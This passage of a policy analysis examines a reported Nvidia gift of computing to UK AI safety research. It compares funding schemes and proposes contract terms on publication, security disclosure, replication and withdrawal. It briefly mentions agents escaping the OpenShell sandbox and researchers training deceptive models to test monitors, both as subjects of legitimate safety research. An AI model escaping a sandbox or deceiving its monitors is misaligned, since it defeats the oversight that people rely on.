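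This takes few resources because the applicants do most of the reviewing. One of UKRI's criteria is whether a project offers a significant opportunity that would be impossible without the machines. That criterion would suit Nvidia's gift particularly well because it would direct the donated hours to research that might not happen otherwise, and such research is the best argument for accepting them. Another criterion, previous use of GPUs, is less suitable because it could favour groups that already work on Nvidia's chips.

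Users of Isambard-AI also accept some public scrutiny. Under the UKRI grant terms in Isambard's *Schedule 1*, the contents of funded proposals go on public websites, and UKRI may have to release further information under the Freedom of Information Act.

The United States has tried something closer to Nvidia's gift. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners. Nvidia promised $30 million in technology over two years. NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects that May, but some donors had already limited what researchers could do with their contributions. For example, OpenAI offered credits for research on AI safety and the effects of AI on society, and Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its model. An independent panel can't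 undo this influence, because the donor chooses the topic before anyone applies. NSF's list of contributions described what each company would provide, but it was not a contract and didn't show whether a donor would see applications or draft papers.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute and several charities and public bodies as funders of the project, alongside companies such as Anthropic. In 2025 applicants sent an expression of interest through DSIT's funding portal, and shortlisted applicants then wrote a full application, according to AISI's *How to apply*. AISI's researchers can help shape the projects. The other funders have some say over the largest projects, because they may consider requests above the usual limit of £1 million. Any right Anthropic has to see drafts would more likely be in the funders' agreements with each other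 than in advice to applicants.

Unlike Nvidia's gift, the Alignment Project covers all of a project's eligible costs in cash, so its funding can pay people to read what agents did. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says the money goes directly to the host organisation.

| Programme | Who chooses projects | What companies do | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR open access | Other applicants, then UKRI and DSIT | Supply equipment | Computing time |
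| US pilot | Federal agencies | Donate resources, sometimes for set topics | Computing time, data and models |
| Alignment Project | AISI runs the competition; funders may consider larger requests | Contribute money or computing | Cash and computing credits |
| Nvidia's gift | Not announced, apart from three named recipients | Nvidia chose the field and pays | Computing time |

Nobody appears to have checked whether research from any of the three existing programmes favoured the companies that supported it. The programmes show that donors can stay out of some decisions, but not that this prevents bias.

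### Results the donor may not like

The contract should give Nvidia no right to read papers before publication. Even if Nvidia could only comment on drafts, researchers would write with the company in mind. This clause would weaken premise 7, and the universities would give up almost nothing by including it.

It needs an exception for security flaws. If a team discovers how an agent can escape from OpenShell, publishing the method immediately would help attackers. Security researchers usually tell the company first and give it time to repair the flaw, often 90 days. The contract could allow the same delay, but only for the description of the flaw, and let the team publish that description when the period ends, whether or not Nvidia has fixed the flaw.

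Keeping drafts from Nvidia would achieve little if the company could still watch the experiments. The cloud companies that host the machines will know who is using them and when, and may be able to see much more unless researchers encrypt their data. The contract should forbid these companies from passing information about particular projects to Nvidia, except what is needed for repairs and billing.

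Researchers should also publish their conflicts of interest, including shares in Nvidia, consultancy work, job offers and other grants. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a result, but it does not stop the researcher from being biased and can even make the bias worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they gave higher estimates, and the people they advised did not discount them enough.

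Few people who see a benchmark score will look up who paid for the research. The researchers could therefore write terms of use that require anyone who advertises a score to name the donor.

None of these terms would reassure a researcher who hopes to work for Nvidia one day. They could help one who worries about losing access to the machines, provided the contract guarantees each project's computing hours in advance and lets the panel decide on renewal.

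### Tests and code that work on other machines

Repeating important benchmarks on another company's chips and tools would test premise 6, that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools produce benchmarks that reflect them. Suppose a team wants to test ten agents, at the 3,200 GPU-hours each estimated earlier. Testing them in two sandboxes on two makes of chip means running everything four times:

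10 agents × 3,200 hours × 4 set-ups = 128,000 GPU-hours

At $3 an hour, the 128,000 hours would cost $384,000, less than 1% of a year's gift. But half of the hours have to be on chips that Nvidia doesn't make, so someone would need to provide $192,000 in cash or 64,000 hours on a public machine.

Zenith, the AMD machine in Cambridge, would be suitable for replication, and the current *AI Research Resource* page offers access to it. But the 10,000 hours allowed for trying out a public machine would not be enough, and the larger open access call covers only Isambard-AI, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The government would have to reserve time on Zenith or pay for AMD chips in a commercial cloud.

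Replication would not catch a faulty scoring rule like the one in the example of agents A and B, so people would still have to read some of the runs.

Portable code would weaken premise 3, that researchers could not replace Nvidia in useful time at a bearable cost. A promise to write it is easy to forget under pressure, so the contract should require a test. Once a year, each large project could run a small version of its main experiment on AMD chips and publish what failed. This would take engineers' time, and some programs would run more slowly. Groups that invent new architectures, as SOFAIR does, may need an exemption for their fastest low-level code. The test would not reduce reliance on American companies as a group.

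### When the gift ends, or stops early

A plan for the sixth year would also weaken premise 3. Instead of giving $50 million of computing a year for five years, Nvidia could, for example, give $50 million a year for four years, $30 million in the fifth and $20 million in the sixth. The total would still be $250 million, and the gift would last as long as the public funding for BOLD and SOFAIR. As the gift shrank, laboratories would also have to look for other machines while they still had some of Nvidia's.

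Alternatively, the government could reserve public computing time for projects that are still running when the gift ends. This would leave less for other scientists, so a panel would have to decide which projects deserved it. There is a precedent in an earlier grant scheme that AISI ran with UKRI. The *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) covers how projects in that scheme can get a second phase of funding.

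The contract also has to limit Nvidia's right to withdraw the machines early. On his October visit to London, Huang said he would stop supplying chips to a customer developing unsafe AI, although he would talk to the company first (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, 2026). That may be sensible with a reckless developer, but safety researchers often build unsafe systems on purpose. For instance, they might train a model to deceive people to test whether a monitor catches it. A contract that let Nvidia withdraw the machines over "unsafe AI" would give the company an excuse to stop much of the research it had offered to support. The university and AISI should judge whether an experiment is too dangerous, and Nvidia should have to give long notice before withdrawing for any other reason. Whatever its terms, the contract would not protect the researchers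 from an American export ban.

### The 2025 memorandum as a precedent

The UK government and Nvidia have written such terms before, in a memorandum signed on 9 June 2025 that covers telecoms research rather than AI safety. The signatories were Chris Bryant, then the telecoms minister, and Ronnie Vasishta, who runs Nvidia's telecoms business.

The agreement contains no exclusivity clause, so universities that took part could also work with AMD or anyone else. The planned activities were "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any future procurement decisions", so the government did not promise to buy anything from Nvidia. The two sides left resources and timelines to later agreements, which means Nvidia did not commit to a particular amount of computing power.

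The passages on tools and standards are more relevant to Bandyopadhyay's warning. Nvidia would provide training to "maximise the impact of NVIDIA’s toolsets", and researchers would help develop open simulation frameworks for "fair benchmarking". DSIT would bring the researchers and Nvidia together to give Britain more influence in the organisations that set global standards. The government therefore openly wanted telecoms research done with Nvidia's tools to influence standards. Openness and fairness were also stated aims, but the memorandum has no clause on who may publish the results, who owns them or whether Nvidia can read them first.

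A similar document for the safety gift would not tie the universities to Nvidia, but it would also give them nothing to enforce if the company reduced the computing time or objected to a paper.

### Two contracts for the same money

Both of these contracts are invented. Each provides computing power that Nvidia values at $50 million a year for five years.

| Clause | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|
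| Amount | $50 million at $14.24 per GPU-hour | A fixed 16.7 million GPU-hours, worth $50 million at $3 each |
| Projects | Nvidia approves each one | An independent panel decides, using AISI's questions for most of the hours |
| Tools | Agents must run in OpenShell | Researchers may install any software |
| Publication | Nvidia reads drafts 60 days in advance | Researchers publish freely, after 90 days' notice of security flaws |
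| Replication | None | Public funds pay to repeat important benchmarks on AMD chips and in a second sandbox |
| Portability | None | Large projects test their code on AMD chips every year |
| Renewal | Nvidia decides every year | Hours guaranteed for five years |
| Sixth year | No plan | The government reserves a third of the yearly hours |

Contract A would largely confirm the warning about standards. It makes premise 5 true by requiring Nvidia's tools, and no replication would reveal how those tools affected the results. A team that found a serious fault in OpenShell would have to show its paper to Nvidia and then ask it for another year of computing. Researchers might well soften their conclusions without anyone telling them to. AISI could still refuse to use the benchmarks, but it would have little independent evidence about them.

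The same contract is weaker evidence for the headline's claim about foreign dependence. Laboratories that built everything around OpenShell could struggle when the gift ended, but at $14.24 an hour the gift would provide only about 3.5 million GPU-hours a year, far too few to matter to Britain as a whole.

Contract B would answer most of the criticism. Researchers could avoid Nvidia's software or publish an embarrassing result without losing their machines. Others could check whether a benchmark's ranking held on different equipment. The sixth-year reserve of about 5.6 million hours would let the most important projects finish, but would use a lot of public computing time. Nvidia would still have directed the money to agents and open models rather than, say, chip tracking. The researchers would still rely on its chips for five years, and some might still want jobs there.

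Contract B also needs public money and staff that nobody has promised. If negotiators could get only two of its clauses, the most valuable would probably be the freedom to choose software and a bar on Nvidia reading drafts. Neither requires new public spending, and a company that wanted independent safety research would struggle to object to them.

### What is public in December 2026

Neither Nvidia nor the universities appear to have published a contract by early December 2026. The public terms are still those in the October announcement, which gives the gift's value, length and hosting, names three recipients and lists the general subjects of research. Radar Digital reported that evaluations would include work with OpenShell and Sentry, but not whether researchers must use them.

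The clauses that separate Contract A from Contract B are therefore still not public. Nvidia has not said how it will price an hour of computing, who will choose most of the projects, whether it can read drafts or on what grounds it can withdraw. Oxford, UCL and Imperial are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can ask them for a contract once they have signed it. The universities could withhold parts whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, but they would first have to weigh that harm against the public interest in knowing the terms.
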